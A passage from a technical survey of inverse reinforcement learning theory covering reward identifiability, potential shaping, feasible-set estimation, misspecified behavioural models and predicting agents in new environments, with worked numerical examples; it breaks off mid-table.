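The observer knows everything on the right-hand side of the formula except V, and Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state. To see why, pick any V and define r by the formula. The value of taking action a, r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], then equals λ ln π(a | s) + V(s). For an entropy-regularised agent, the value of a state is λ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(action value / λ) over all actions. This equals V(s) because the probabilities π(a | s) sum to 1. The chosen V is therefore consistent with r, and it is the only such function because γ is below 1. An agent with this reward function would follow exactly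 the observed policy.

Counting gives the same answer. With 100 states and four actions, a reward function has 400 numbers. The policy has three independent probabilities in each state, or 300 numbers, so 100 remain undetermined, one for each state. With a single state, the term V − γV is the same for every action, so the only ambiguity is an added constant.

A method that returns one reward function has to choose V. Cao and colleagues argue that a common form of maximum-entropy IRL amounts to assuming that V is constant, as if the demonstrator cared only about immediate reward.

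### Two explanations of a coin-flipping agent

An agent in an environment with two states, A and B, chooses between two actions, stay and switch, with probability one half each in both states. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, λ ln π is −0.693 throughout. The simplest choice of V, zero everywhere, gives a reward of −0.693 for both actions in both states. Setting V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 0 gives a very different reward function.

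| State and action | Next state | Reward if V = 0 | Reward if V(A) = 10, V(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| A, switch | B | −0.693 | 9.307 |
| B, stay | B | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| B, switch | A | −0.693 | −9.693 |

With the first reward function, the agent chooses either action with equal probability because both are equally good. With the second, an agent in A receives 9.307 if it switches, but it can do so again only after returning to A, which gives a reward of −9.693. If it stays, it receives only 0.307 but remains in A, which has a value of 10. After discounting, both options are worth 9.307, so it again chooses either with equal probability.

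Now suppose the switch in A breaks, so that pressing it leaves the agent in A. The first reward function still predicts that the agent will press it half the time. Under the second, the agent can collect a reward of 9.307 at every step without leaving A, and it presses the switch 99.99% of the time. The second reward function also predicts that an agent in B would now give up reward to reach A in 99.97% of its decisions, up from 50%, although nothing in B has changed.

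The STARC distance also changes. In the original environment, all policies have the same expected return under each reward function, so the distance between the two functions is zero. After the switch breaks, policies differ in expected return under the second function, and the distance is 0.5. Two reward functions can therefore be equivalent in the environment where the observer collected its data and far apart in another.

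### When the ambiguity is harmless

The second reward function is an example of *potential shaping*. Take any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. Cao and colleagues credit Ng and colleagues (1999) with proving that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. The second column of rewards in the table is the first column shaped with Φ = −V.

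Shaping changed the behaviour completely in the broken-switch example because the table attaches the reward of 9.307 to the action "switch in A", so the agent keeps receiving it after the switch stops working. If the reward is attached to the transition from A to B instead, using a broken switch gives the same 0.307 as staying, and the agent again chooses between the two actions with equal probability. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore lets rewards depend on the next state as well, and shows that this reveals structure that Cao and colleagues' analysis misses.

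If rewards belong to transitions, changing the transition probabilities cannot reveal a shaping term, but the term also causes no errors when the observer predicts behaviour under new probabilities. Changing the discount factor can both reveal the term and cause such errors, because the term cancels only for the γ used in it. If the agent in the example had γ = 0.5, the second reward function would make it switch in 98.2% of its decisions in A and only 1.8% in B.

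### What a second environment adds

For rewards attached to actions, an observer can remove most of the ambiguity by watching the same agent, or two agents with the same reward function, in different environments. Suppose two candidate reward functions both fit the behaviour in the first environment. By the formula for r, their difference must have the form w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] for some function w. If both candidates also fit in the second environment, the same difference must equal w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)], where γ̃ and Ẽ are the discount factor and the expectation there. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if

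w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for all states and actions

forces at least one of w and w̃ to be constant. The two candidates can then differ only by a constant, so the observer knows the reward function up to that constant.

The working and broken switches form such a pair. In A, the equation for "stay" gives w̃(A) = w(A). The equation for "switch" is w(A) − 0.9w(B) = 0.1w̃(A), and substituting the first result gives w(A) = w(B). If the world also contained states C and D, cut off from A and B, the broken switch would give no information about the rewards there. Cao and colleagues note that the condition usually holds if the actions affect the transitions in sufficiently varied ways.

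Satisfying the condition is not always enough in practice, because the observer has to estimate both policies. Suppose the switch in A fails only 1% of the time. The two environments are still value-distinguishing, but so similar that the candidate reward functions make almost the same predictions.

| Environment | Chance of switching in A, reward with V = 0 | Chance of switching in A, reward with V(A) = 10 |
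|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% |
| Switch in A always fails | 50% | 99.99% |
| Switch in A fails 1% of the time | 50% | 51.2% |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 50% | 98.2% |
| Last step before a known end | 50% | 99.99% |

A handful of decisions would separate the two candidates if the switch always failed, but if it failed 1% of the time, the observer would need about 6,500 decisions in A before the difference between 50% and 51.2% reached two standard errors. Cao and colleagues describe this in terms of the conditioning of the system of equations, which is how much a small error in the estimated policies grows when the observer solves for the reward.

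The last row of the table concerns an agent that knows when its task will end. At the final step, its choice depends only on the immediate reward, assuming the final state carries no reward of its own. One step earlier, its choice also depends on how much better one resulting state is than the other. A deadline can therefore substitute for a second environment, provided the reward function stays the same throughout. Cao and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the agent can remain in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, and the task lasts at least d + 1 steps. Two steps are enough for the example with A and B.

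### Experiments the observer chooses

An observer that can design the environments can look for those that reveal the most. Amin and Singh study an observer that may choose any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions, and then sees the agent's optimal policy. They prove that a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible.

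A small example shows where a logarithm can come from. Three states have rewards 0, x and 1, and the observer wants to know x. It builds an environment in which an agent in the middle state can either stay there forever or gamble, moving permanently to the best state with probability p or to the worst with probability 1 − p. An optimal agent stays if x is above p and gambles if x is below p. The observer can find x to within 0.001 in ten experiments by starting at p = 0.5 and halving the remaining interval each time. Economists measure people's utility functions with similar gambles. With more states, the observer can include a gamble for each intermediate state in the same environment, so it does not need a separate series of experiments for each one.

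An optimal agent's choices show only which action it prefers. An entropy-regularised agent's choices also show how strongly it prefers that action, which is why two environments can be enough in Cao and colleagues' result. If the observer knows λ, these choices also reveal the scale of the rewards, whereas an optimal agent's behaviour leaves both the scale and an added constant undetermined.

Most observers cannot change how an environment works, but they may be able to choose among several environments, for example by asking a driver to cross different kinds of terrain or putting a mouse in several mazes. For a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh show that a greedy method, which always picks the environment expected to reveal the most next, comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible choice. Amin, Jiang and Singh later studied an observer that has to act on a person's behalf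 while it learns. It faces a sequence of tasks, receives a demonstration whenever it surprises the person by acting suboptimally, and tries to keep the number of surprises low.

### Estimating the whole feasible set

Where experiments are not available, the observer can try to estimate the entire feasible reward set instead of picking one member. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for an optimal agent whose task lasts H steps, with rewards between −1 and 1. At each step h, every feasible reward function has the form

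r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − (a penalty of zero or more, if the agent never takes a in s).

The V terms allow the same freedom as in the entropy-regularised case, but without discounting, and the penalty replaces λ ln π(a | s). If an optimal agent never takes an action, its behaviour doesn't show whether that action is slightly worse than the best one or disastrous.

Metelli and colleagues measure the error of an estimated set of feasible reward functions by its *Hausdorff distance* from the true set. This is the largest distance from any reward function in either set to the closest one in the other, where the distance between two reward functions is the largest difference in any single reward. If the Hausdorff distance is at most ε, every feasible reward function is within ε of one in the estimate, and every reward function in the estimate is within ε of a feasible one.

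They assume a *generative model*, which means that the observer can pick any state and action, see a sample of what happens next, and ask the demonstrator what it would do there. With S states and A actions, they prove that in the worst case every algorithm needs at least on the order of

(H³ S A / ε²) · ( ln(1/δ) + S )

samples to achieve an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. An algorithm that samples all states and actions equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the task takes eight times as many. In large environments, the requirement grows with the square of the number of states.

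Assuming more about the reward, for example that it depends only on the state, can shrink the set but can also make the estimate unstable. Suppose a demonstrator chooses an action that leads to X with probability 0.51 and to Y otherwise, when it could have had an even chance of each. If only the state matters, X must be at least as good as Y. But an observer that estimates the probability as 0.49 will conclude that Y is at least as good as X. In an example of this kind, Metelli and colleagues show that the Hausdorff distance is at least 1, however small the error in the transition probabilities. They find similar jumps if the reward has to stay the same over time or if the demonstrator's action has to be better than the others by a fixed margin. Without such restrictions, the set changes smoothly because a small change to the reward for the action itself can compensate for the error.

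Other guarantees cover observers with different access to the environment. According to *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), Metelli and colleagues proved the first upper bound on the number of samples in 2021, for discounted tasks with a generative model. In 2022, Lindner and colleagues introduced AceIRL, an active exploration method for an observer that cannot jump to a chosen state and must reach it by acting. However, *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) reports that later researchers found a major issue with the learning framework behind that work, so its guarantee is less secure. For an observer with only a fixed set of recordings, *Offline Inverse RL* reports an upper bound of order H⁴S²C*/ε², where C* is larger when the recordings cover the relevant situations poorly.

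Active exploration of this kind helps the observer estimate the feasible set of one environment with fewer samples. Unlike the experiments of Amin and Singh, it does not shrink the true set.

None of these theorems bounds the distance between the true reward function and the one the observer picks from the set. Constant rewards of −1 and of 1 are feasible for every policy, so even a perfectly estimated set contains two reward functions that are 2 apart, the largest distance possible. Subtracting constants would remove this pair but not the zero reward, whose STARC distance from every reward function that ranks some policies above others is 0.5. It also would not separate (0, 0.9, 1) from (0.9, 0, 1) in the three-room example.

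### Demonstrators who are not optimal

The feasible set in these results depends on the demonstrator being optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a declared limit, ε_k, on the mistakes of each demonstrator k. The observer keeps only the reward functions under which each demonstrator k's return is at most ε_k below the best possible. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions, because otherwise scaling down any reward function could make it meet these limits.

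Suppose two people repeatedly choose among three dishes, and the true reward function is (1, 0, 0). One person picks the first and second dishes equally often, while the other alternates between the first and third. Both lose 0.5 a meal compared with always choosing the first dish, and the observer knows that neither loses more than this. The first person's choices alone are compatible with (0, 1, 0), under which that person would also lose 0.5. The second person would lose 1 under this reward function, so their choices rule it out. But (0, 2/3, 1/3) keeps both people's losses within the limit, even though it gives no value to the best dish.

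More data can shrink the set but never enlarge it, since each demonstrator adds another test. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below α/N. Here α is the share of time it spends on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and N is the number of pairs they did visit. If earlier demonstrators visited 20 pairs and the new one spends 40% of its time on other pairs, the set is guaranteed to shrink when the limit is below 0.02. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with dishes, it requires a limit below 0.25, but the second person excluded a reward function with a limit of 0.5.

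They also bound how badly the truly optimal policy could perform under any reward function left in the set. One bound applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. For example, if the mixture's visits to state-action pairs differ from the optimal policy's by a total of 0.05, and the corresponding average of the limits is 0.02, the optimal policy loses at most 0.07 in average return per step under every remaining reward function.

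Another bound requires the demonstrators to be varied enough that, for every seriously wrong reward function, at least one of them would exceed its limit, but none of them has to be close to optimal. Kim and colleagues also construct data on which standard maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep choosing a wrong reward function by a constant margin, while the first bound on their own set becomes as small as desired.

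This works only if the limits are correct. If the observer declares that a demonstrator loses at most 0.1 when it loses 0.3, the test may exclude the true reward function, and adding demonstrators cannot restore it. With correct limits, the true reward function stays in the set, but so does one that assigns everything the same value, because every demonstrator is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues point out that a solver may return this useless answer, so they add criteria for choosing among the remaining reward functions.

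## Wrong assumptions about how the agent chooses

The theorems about noisy and optimal agents assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward function into behaviour. Real people procrastinate, forget things and misjudge risks, and no standard behavioural model describes all of this. An observer with the wrong behavioural model can still predict actions well by adjusting its estimate of the reward function until the predictions fit, but that estimate then absorbs the model's error.

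### A procrastinator who seems not to care

Steinhardt and Evans simulate an observer that watches Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Each day she either works, for a reward of −1, or relaxes. Doing the work earns her a later reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. Alice relaxes for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth. The observer tries to infer R from her choices.

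Alice may care a great deal about the paper and still put it off if she is a *hyperbolic discounter*, who divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd. Suppose k is 1, the work itself has a value of −1, and a reward of 20 arrives ten days after the work. Working today is worth −1 + 20/11, or 0.82, to her. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 20/12, or 1.17, so she waits. She makes the same comparison every morning until the last day, when she works because waiting would get her nothing.

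Steinhardt and Evans's first observer assumes that Alice is optimal apart from random noise. After she relaxes for six days, it is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. If R is greater than the cost of the work, relaxing is always slightly worse than working at once, so a Boltzmann-rational agent would relax on any given day with a probability of at most one half, and on all six days with a probability of at most 1 in 64. If R is less than the cost, an agent with little noise would almost certainly relax on all six days. When Alice does write the paper, the observer attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returns almost to where it started. A second observer, whose model allows for hyperbolic discounting, never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

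A behavioural model also includes assumptions about what the agent can do and what it knows. If the observer wrongly believes a person could have taken some action, it may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid that action. If the observer doesn't model forgetting, it may conclude that someone who keeps resetting a password intends to do so.

### Misspecification robustness

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors of this kind are harmless. Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes and g the one that describes the agent. Each of them turns a reward function into a policy. With unlimited data, the observer learns the agent's policy g(R*) and returns some reward function R that would produce the same policy under its own model:

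f(R) = g(R*).

The assumed model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if every R that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R*. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f would lead to an equivalent reward function if f were correct, and that f can produce every policy that g can, so the observer never sees behaviour that f rules out.

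Skalse and Abate prove that an assumed model f is robust to the real agent's model g exactly when the real agent behaves like an agent that follows f with an equivalent reward function. A wrong β therefore leaves the ranking right, because it only rescales the inferred rewards.

They apply this test to three common models: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and *maximum causal entropy*. The last describes the entropy-regularised agent that Cao and colleagues studied, which values keeping its future choices random as well as collecting reward.

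| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None (the ranking is ambiguous even without an error) |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann model tolerates the most error in assumptions about how the agent chooses. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9, and a person takes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, perhaps because the second is a habit. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model correctly infers that the first action is best, but ranks the second above the third. The observer's estimate has a STARC distance of 0.65 from the true reward function.

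An observer can misidentify even the best action if the agent does not take it most often. Alice relaxes on eight days when working would be better. A maximum-causal-entropy agent can also favour a worse action. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with a single option, while another gives 0.9 and leads to a state with ten equally good options, after which the task ends. With γ = 0.9 and a weight of 1 on entropy, having ten options adds 0.9 · ln 10, or about 2.1, to the value of the second action. The agent therefore takes the second action 88% of the time, and a Boltzmann observer would conclude that this action is the better one.

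None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even if the observer only needs the optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove this for every behavioural model in which the agent ignores changes to the reward that cannot affect its ranking of policies, a class that includes most natural models. The discount result holds in any environment where actions can affect what happens next. These theorems require exact equivalence, however, and in 2023 Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct optimal policies.

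### How a small error in the discount factor can ruin the estimate

In the worst case, a slightly wrong assumption can lead to a large error in the learned reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure this error by STARC distance instead of requiring the learned reward to be equivalent to the true one. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, however small, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below any threshold under 0.5. An observer can already keep the error to at most 0.5 by ignoring the data and always returning a reward of zero.

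A loan shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can borrow whenever it likes. It receives 990, pays 10 for each further step that it keeps the loan, and pays 1,000 in the step when it ends the loan. At a discount factor of 0.99, these payments cancel exactly, whether the agent repays at once or never. Its behaviour is therefore the same as if the loan did not exist. (The loan is a case of potential shaping, with Φ equal to 1,000 while the agent is in debt.)

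An observer that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 sees that the agent is indifferent to borrowing, and may return a reward function that omits the loan. But at 0.98, the true reward function makes the loan worth 10 if the agent repays it on the next step and 500 if it never repays. If the agent's other rewards are around 1, the loan largely determines how policies rank, so omitting it can make the ranking badly wrong. A smaller error in the discount factor can do as much damage if the loan is larger.

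Evaluating the result at the correct discount factor doesn't solve the problem. An agent with a discount factor of 0.98 would be indifferent to a loan that gives it 980 now and requires it to pay 20 a step and then a final 1,000. The observer therefore cannot tell whether its estimate should include such a loan, and at a discount factor of 0.99 the loan would cost the agent at least 10.

Wrong transition probabilities have a similar effect. A bet that wins or loses 1,000 at even odds has an expected reward of zero, so it does not affect the agent's choices. If the observer believes the chance of winning is 51%, the observer would calculate an expected reward of 20 for the same bet.

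The theorem allows the reward function to contain loans and bets of any size, and a single bad case invalidates the guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions could help. For example, if the observer knows that only one transition carries any reward, the observer can still find the optimal policies with the wrong discount factor, because the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But such a restriction helps only if the true reward function satisfies it. Measuring the discount factor more accurately is hard, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely.

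### Reward functions that produce almost the same behaviour

The assumed model may also predict slightly wrong action probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that the estimated reward function is guaranteed to stay within ε of the true one under every such error of at most δ if and only if reward functions more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. They also show that, when policies are compared by Euclidean distance, no continuous behavioural model meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. The Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models are both continuous, so neither meets it.

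If an agent is nearly indifferent between actions, a small error about how often it takes each one can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. With β = 1, agents with rewards (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) take the first action 50.25% and 49.75% of the time. The STARC distance between these reward functions is 1, but an error of half a percentage point in these probabilities is enough to mistake one for the other. The mistake matters little in this example, because choosing the wrong action lowers the agent's reward by only 0.01.

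Nearly perfect agents cause the same problem, with worse consequences. At β = 100, agents with the familiar rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) both take the first action about 99.995% of the time, so a tiny error can lead the observer to confuse two reward functions that are far apart. Knowing upper and lower limits on the size of the canonicalised reward function would rule out both extremes and restore some guarantee for the Boltzmann model. Clearly different reward functions would then produce policies that differ by at least some minimum amount, though this could be very small.

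### When a better model of the person gives a better reward estimate

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion under stronger assumptions. Its observer describes the reward function with a list of parameters θ, such as the position of a landing pad, and picks the parameters that make the recorded actions most likely.

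Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result. For any recorded data, any assumed model and any environment with continuous actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as desired to the assumed model in every state, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half its largest possible value. This person's most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones, and the construction changes the person's behaviour only at those actions. With continuous actions, it can make one exact steering angle much more likely without noticeably changing how often the person steers in roughly that direction. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

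Their positive result requires the assumed and true models to be *strongly log-concave* in θ. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards by at least some constant c in every direction. Intuitively, if a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single θ fits the person's behaviour best under the true model. The expected squared error then satisfies

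E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D_KL,

where θ̃ is the estimate, θ* is the true value and D_KL is the average KL divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one, in the states that the person visits.

The reason is easiest to see with unlimited data. At the true parameters, the wrong model's log loss exceeds the lowest possible log loss by D_KL, so fitting different parameters can reduce it by at most D_KL. If the true parameters are a distance x from the best-fitting ones, log-concavity means that the loss at the true parameters is at least (c/2)x² higher. So (c/2)x² is at most D_KL, which gives the bound.

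The constant c can be very small. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with two actions whose rewards differ by at most 1, the factor 2/c is about 12 at β = 5 but about 440 at β = 10. If D_KL is 0.01 nats, the bound limits the error in the reward gap to about 0.35 at β = 5. At β = 10 the limit is 2.1, which is useless because the error can't exceed 2 anyway.

Hong and colleagues also bound D_KL when the observer has the wrong discount factor. If A is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward in absolute size, γ̃ the assumed discount factor and γ* the person's own, then

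D_KL ≤ 2·A·R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound is 8.9 nats. A model that gives all four actions equal probability never has a divergence above 1.39 nats, so the bound is too loose to be useful here. It does imply that the divergence goes to zero as the discount factors converge.

This is consistent with the result about loans, because if the reward function can include loans of any size, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which breaks the assumption that only one θ fits best. Skalse and Abate argue that this assumption is false in most real cases and that log-concavity is largely unexamined. They also object to Hong and colleagues measuring the error as a raw distance between parameters. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limits and give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity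 fails.

Their experiments test the relationship more directly. In small grid worlds, a simulated person heads for a goal of unknown value but underestimates the chance of slipping or cares too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, the observer must infer the pad's position. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the imitated human policy into the observer's model, the estimated position of the pad became more accurate, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a large reward error. But the observer was estimating a single number, which left little room for the kinds of ambiguity that loans and bets create.

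### Why simplicity does not separate goals from biases

A fixed behavioural model is likely to be wrong, so an observer might try to learn the person's biases and goals together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone cannot separate biases from goals, even if the observer prefers simpler explanations.

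1. A *planner* p turns a reward function R into a policy π, so p(R) = π. It contains all of the person's biases.
2. The observer knows π and the environment perfectly but has no other information.
3. Every reward function is compatible with π. For any R, there is a planner that turns R into π, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces π.
4. A natural measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair (p, R). A program for any compatible pair can also produce π with one more short step, by applying p to R. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
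5. Several absurd pairs need only a description of π and a few extra instructions, so they are among the simplest compatible pairs.
6. Reversing both parts of any pair gives another that fits equally well and is almost as simple. The reversed planner −p treats every reward function as its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Alice's nine days are compatible with all of these explanations:

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
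|---|---|
| To get the paper written | Hyperbolic discounting |
| Not to get the paper written | Hyperbolic discounting, but in pursuit of the opposite of what she wants |
| To relax for eight days and then work | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To do anything except that | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |

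Watching Alice in other environments would not show which explanation is correct, because the reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour as the original in every environment. In the three-room example, locking a room revealed what the agent preferred because the observer knew that the agent was optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that for any policy an assistant might follow, there is a possible reward function under which the policy's regret is at least half the maximum possible.

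The proof shows only that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest. The claim that the sensible explanation is much more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that a full account of a person's biases has to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price they would pay for wine or chocolate. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. These details add information that π does not contain.

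The claim about reversed pairs does not depend on the conjecture, but it depends on the programming language. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves the probability of an explanation. If reversing a pair adds ten bits, the prior makes the original about 1,000 times as likely as the reversed pair. That difference would come from how easily the language expresses a reversal, not from anything Alice did.

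### What each reply has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves respond by adding *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann thus accept that behaviour is not enough, and they replace the preference for simplicity with stronger assumptions. Observing behaviour cannot test these assumptions, because the explanations they exclude predict the same actions as the ones they allow. Asking Alice what she wants does not avoid the problem, since her answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that she is trying to tell the truth.

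A different reply is to learn the person's biases from tasks where the observer already knows the reward function. This changes premise 2, because the observer has information besides behaviour. If the observer knows that Alice wants the paper written, it can rule out the explanation in which she wants the opposite. If it sees her behave differently when the reward changes, it can also rule out a fixed routine. But it has to assume that Alice has the same biases in other tasks, and that she was pursuing the reward function it was given for the known tasks. If an experimenter pays her for each point in a game but she is mostly trying to finish early, the observer will learn the wrong biases.

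Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a system could learn the planner in practice. They represented it as a *differentiable planner*, which a system can adjust gradually to fit demonstrations, as it would when training a neural network. Learning the planner sometimes gave better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner only approximates exact planning, and the approximation lost much more accuracy than learning gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, observers would need to combine learning with knowledge of specific human biases.

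The observer can also restrict the planners it considers, as Steinhardt and Evans's second observer does by allowing only noise and hyperbolic discounting. This restriction is a normative assumption because it excludes reversed planners and fixed routines from the start. Hong and colleagues' bound similarly applies only after the observer has chosen a model close to the person's real behaviour at the true reward. A fixed routine could match that behaviour perfectly, but it would not be strongly log-concave, because its predictions do not depend on the reward.

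An agent's biases can even help an observer that models them correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever the two rewards are worth, so its behaviour does not show which is larger. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one. According to Hong and colleagues, Chan and colleagues found that an observer that knows a person's type of irrationality can infer the reward better from that person than from an optimal demonstrator. Their experiments also confirmed that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors.

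### Assumed and learned models of a driver

An observer that only needs to predict actions can avoid assumptions about goals. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compares prediction with and without such assumptions in a simulated driving task. The robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes and a simulated human driver behind it. It gets the most reward by merging into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room.

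One version of the robot assumed that the human maximises a weighted sum of known features, such as progress and distance from other cars, and learned the weights by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Another used a neural network trained to predict the human's actions without assuming any goals. When the assumption was exactly right, the IRL version performed well from the start. The neural network's training data had no examples of a human responding to a car merging in front, so the robot let the human pass. Collecting data from its own driving didn't help, because it never tried the merge. The network reached the same performance only after the researchers added drives by a robot that could already predict how the human would respond, and it needed about ten times as much data.

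Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated human in eight ways that broke the assumption, for example by adding blind spots or making the driver plan only one step ahead. The IRL version still did better with little data. The neural network caught up in most cases but never did better. The researchers expect that neural networks would do better in other tasks, given enough data of the right kind, but their experiment does not show this.

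Against an aggressive driver, the IRL version wrongly predicted that the human would slow down, so the result did not mean that it had the more accurate model. The robot planned only a few steps ahead, and a correct prediction would have made merging look like a bad idea over that short period. The wrong prediction led it to merge, which got more reward over the whole drive. In an earlier version of the task, the robot approached from behind and tried to get the human to move out of its lane. Almost any wrong prediction led to the right plan in that version, so the researchers redesigned the task to make the human's reactions matter more.

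## From the observed environment to a new one

An agent model can fit perfectly in one environment and fail in another, as when two reward functions predicted the same behaviour until a switch broke. Not knowing the agent's beliefs can cause the same problem. An observer that knows exactly what an agent wants may still not know what the agent expects to happen in an environment where it hasn't been observed.

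### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this second problem. An observer sees the agent's decisions, the information available to the agent, and the resulting utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1. The environment then changes, and the observer has to predict what the agent will do.

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to an internal *causal model*. This is a set of rules that compute each variable from its causes, some of which are hidden. An *intervention* replaces one rule and leaves the others unchanged. For instance, a drug that holds a patient's blood pressure at a set level replaces the rule that computes it from diet and fitness. The agent doesn't need to contain such rules, as long as it behaves as if it did.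 Bellot and colleagues cite earlier results showing that agents able to solve tasks in many environments do behave this way.

An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its internal model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision there. A grounded agent can still have the wrong rules, because different rules can produce the same probabilities. After a change, the agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

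To rule out a decision d*, the observer needs an alternative d that the agent must consider better. The *preference gap* is the utility the agent expects from d minus the utility it expects from d*. The observer doesn't know the gap, but it can work out the smallest gap that any grounded agent could have. If that minimum is above zero, the agent will not choose d*.

Suppose the change fixes a variable Z at the value z, and the agent has to decide in a context c. For each decision d, let p_d be the probability, in the original environment, that the context is c and Z equals z. Let u_d be the average utility in those cases, and let q_d be the probability that Z has some other value. Theorem 1 states that a grounded agent is weakly predictable if and only if some pair of decisions d and d* satisfies

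u_d p_d / (p_d + q_d) > (u_d* p_d* + q_d*) / (p_d* + q_d*).

The left side is the lowest utility the agent could expect from d after the change, and the right side is the highest it could expect from d*. If Z would have been z anyway, the intervention makes no difference, so the original data show what the agent expects. In all other cases, which have total probability q_d, the agent may believe anything, so the formula counts them as complete failures for d and complete successes for d*.

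Without a context, both denominators equal 1. If Y is always either 0 or 1, the condition then reduces to

P_d(Y = 1, z) + P_d*(Y = 0, z) > 1,

where P_d and P_d* are the probabilities in the original environment under each decision.

### Why neither treatment can be ruled out

In the main example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Y is 1 if the patient does well, and Z is a blood pressure reading of 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes Z at 1.

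The table shows how each type of patient does in the original environment, and what two possible internal models predict for patients on the drug. Each pair of numbers gives the outcome under treatment 0, then treatment 1.

| Patient type | Z without the drug | Original outcomes | Model A, with the drug | Model B, with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
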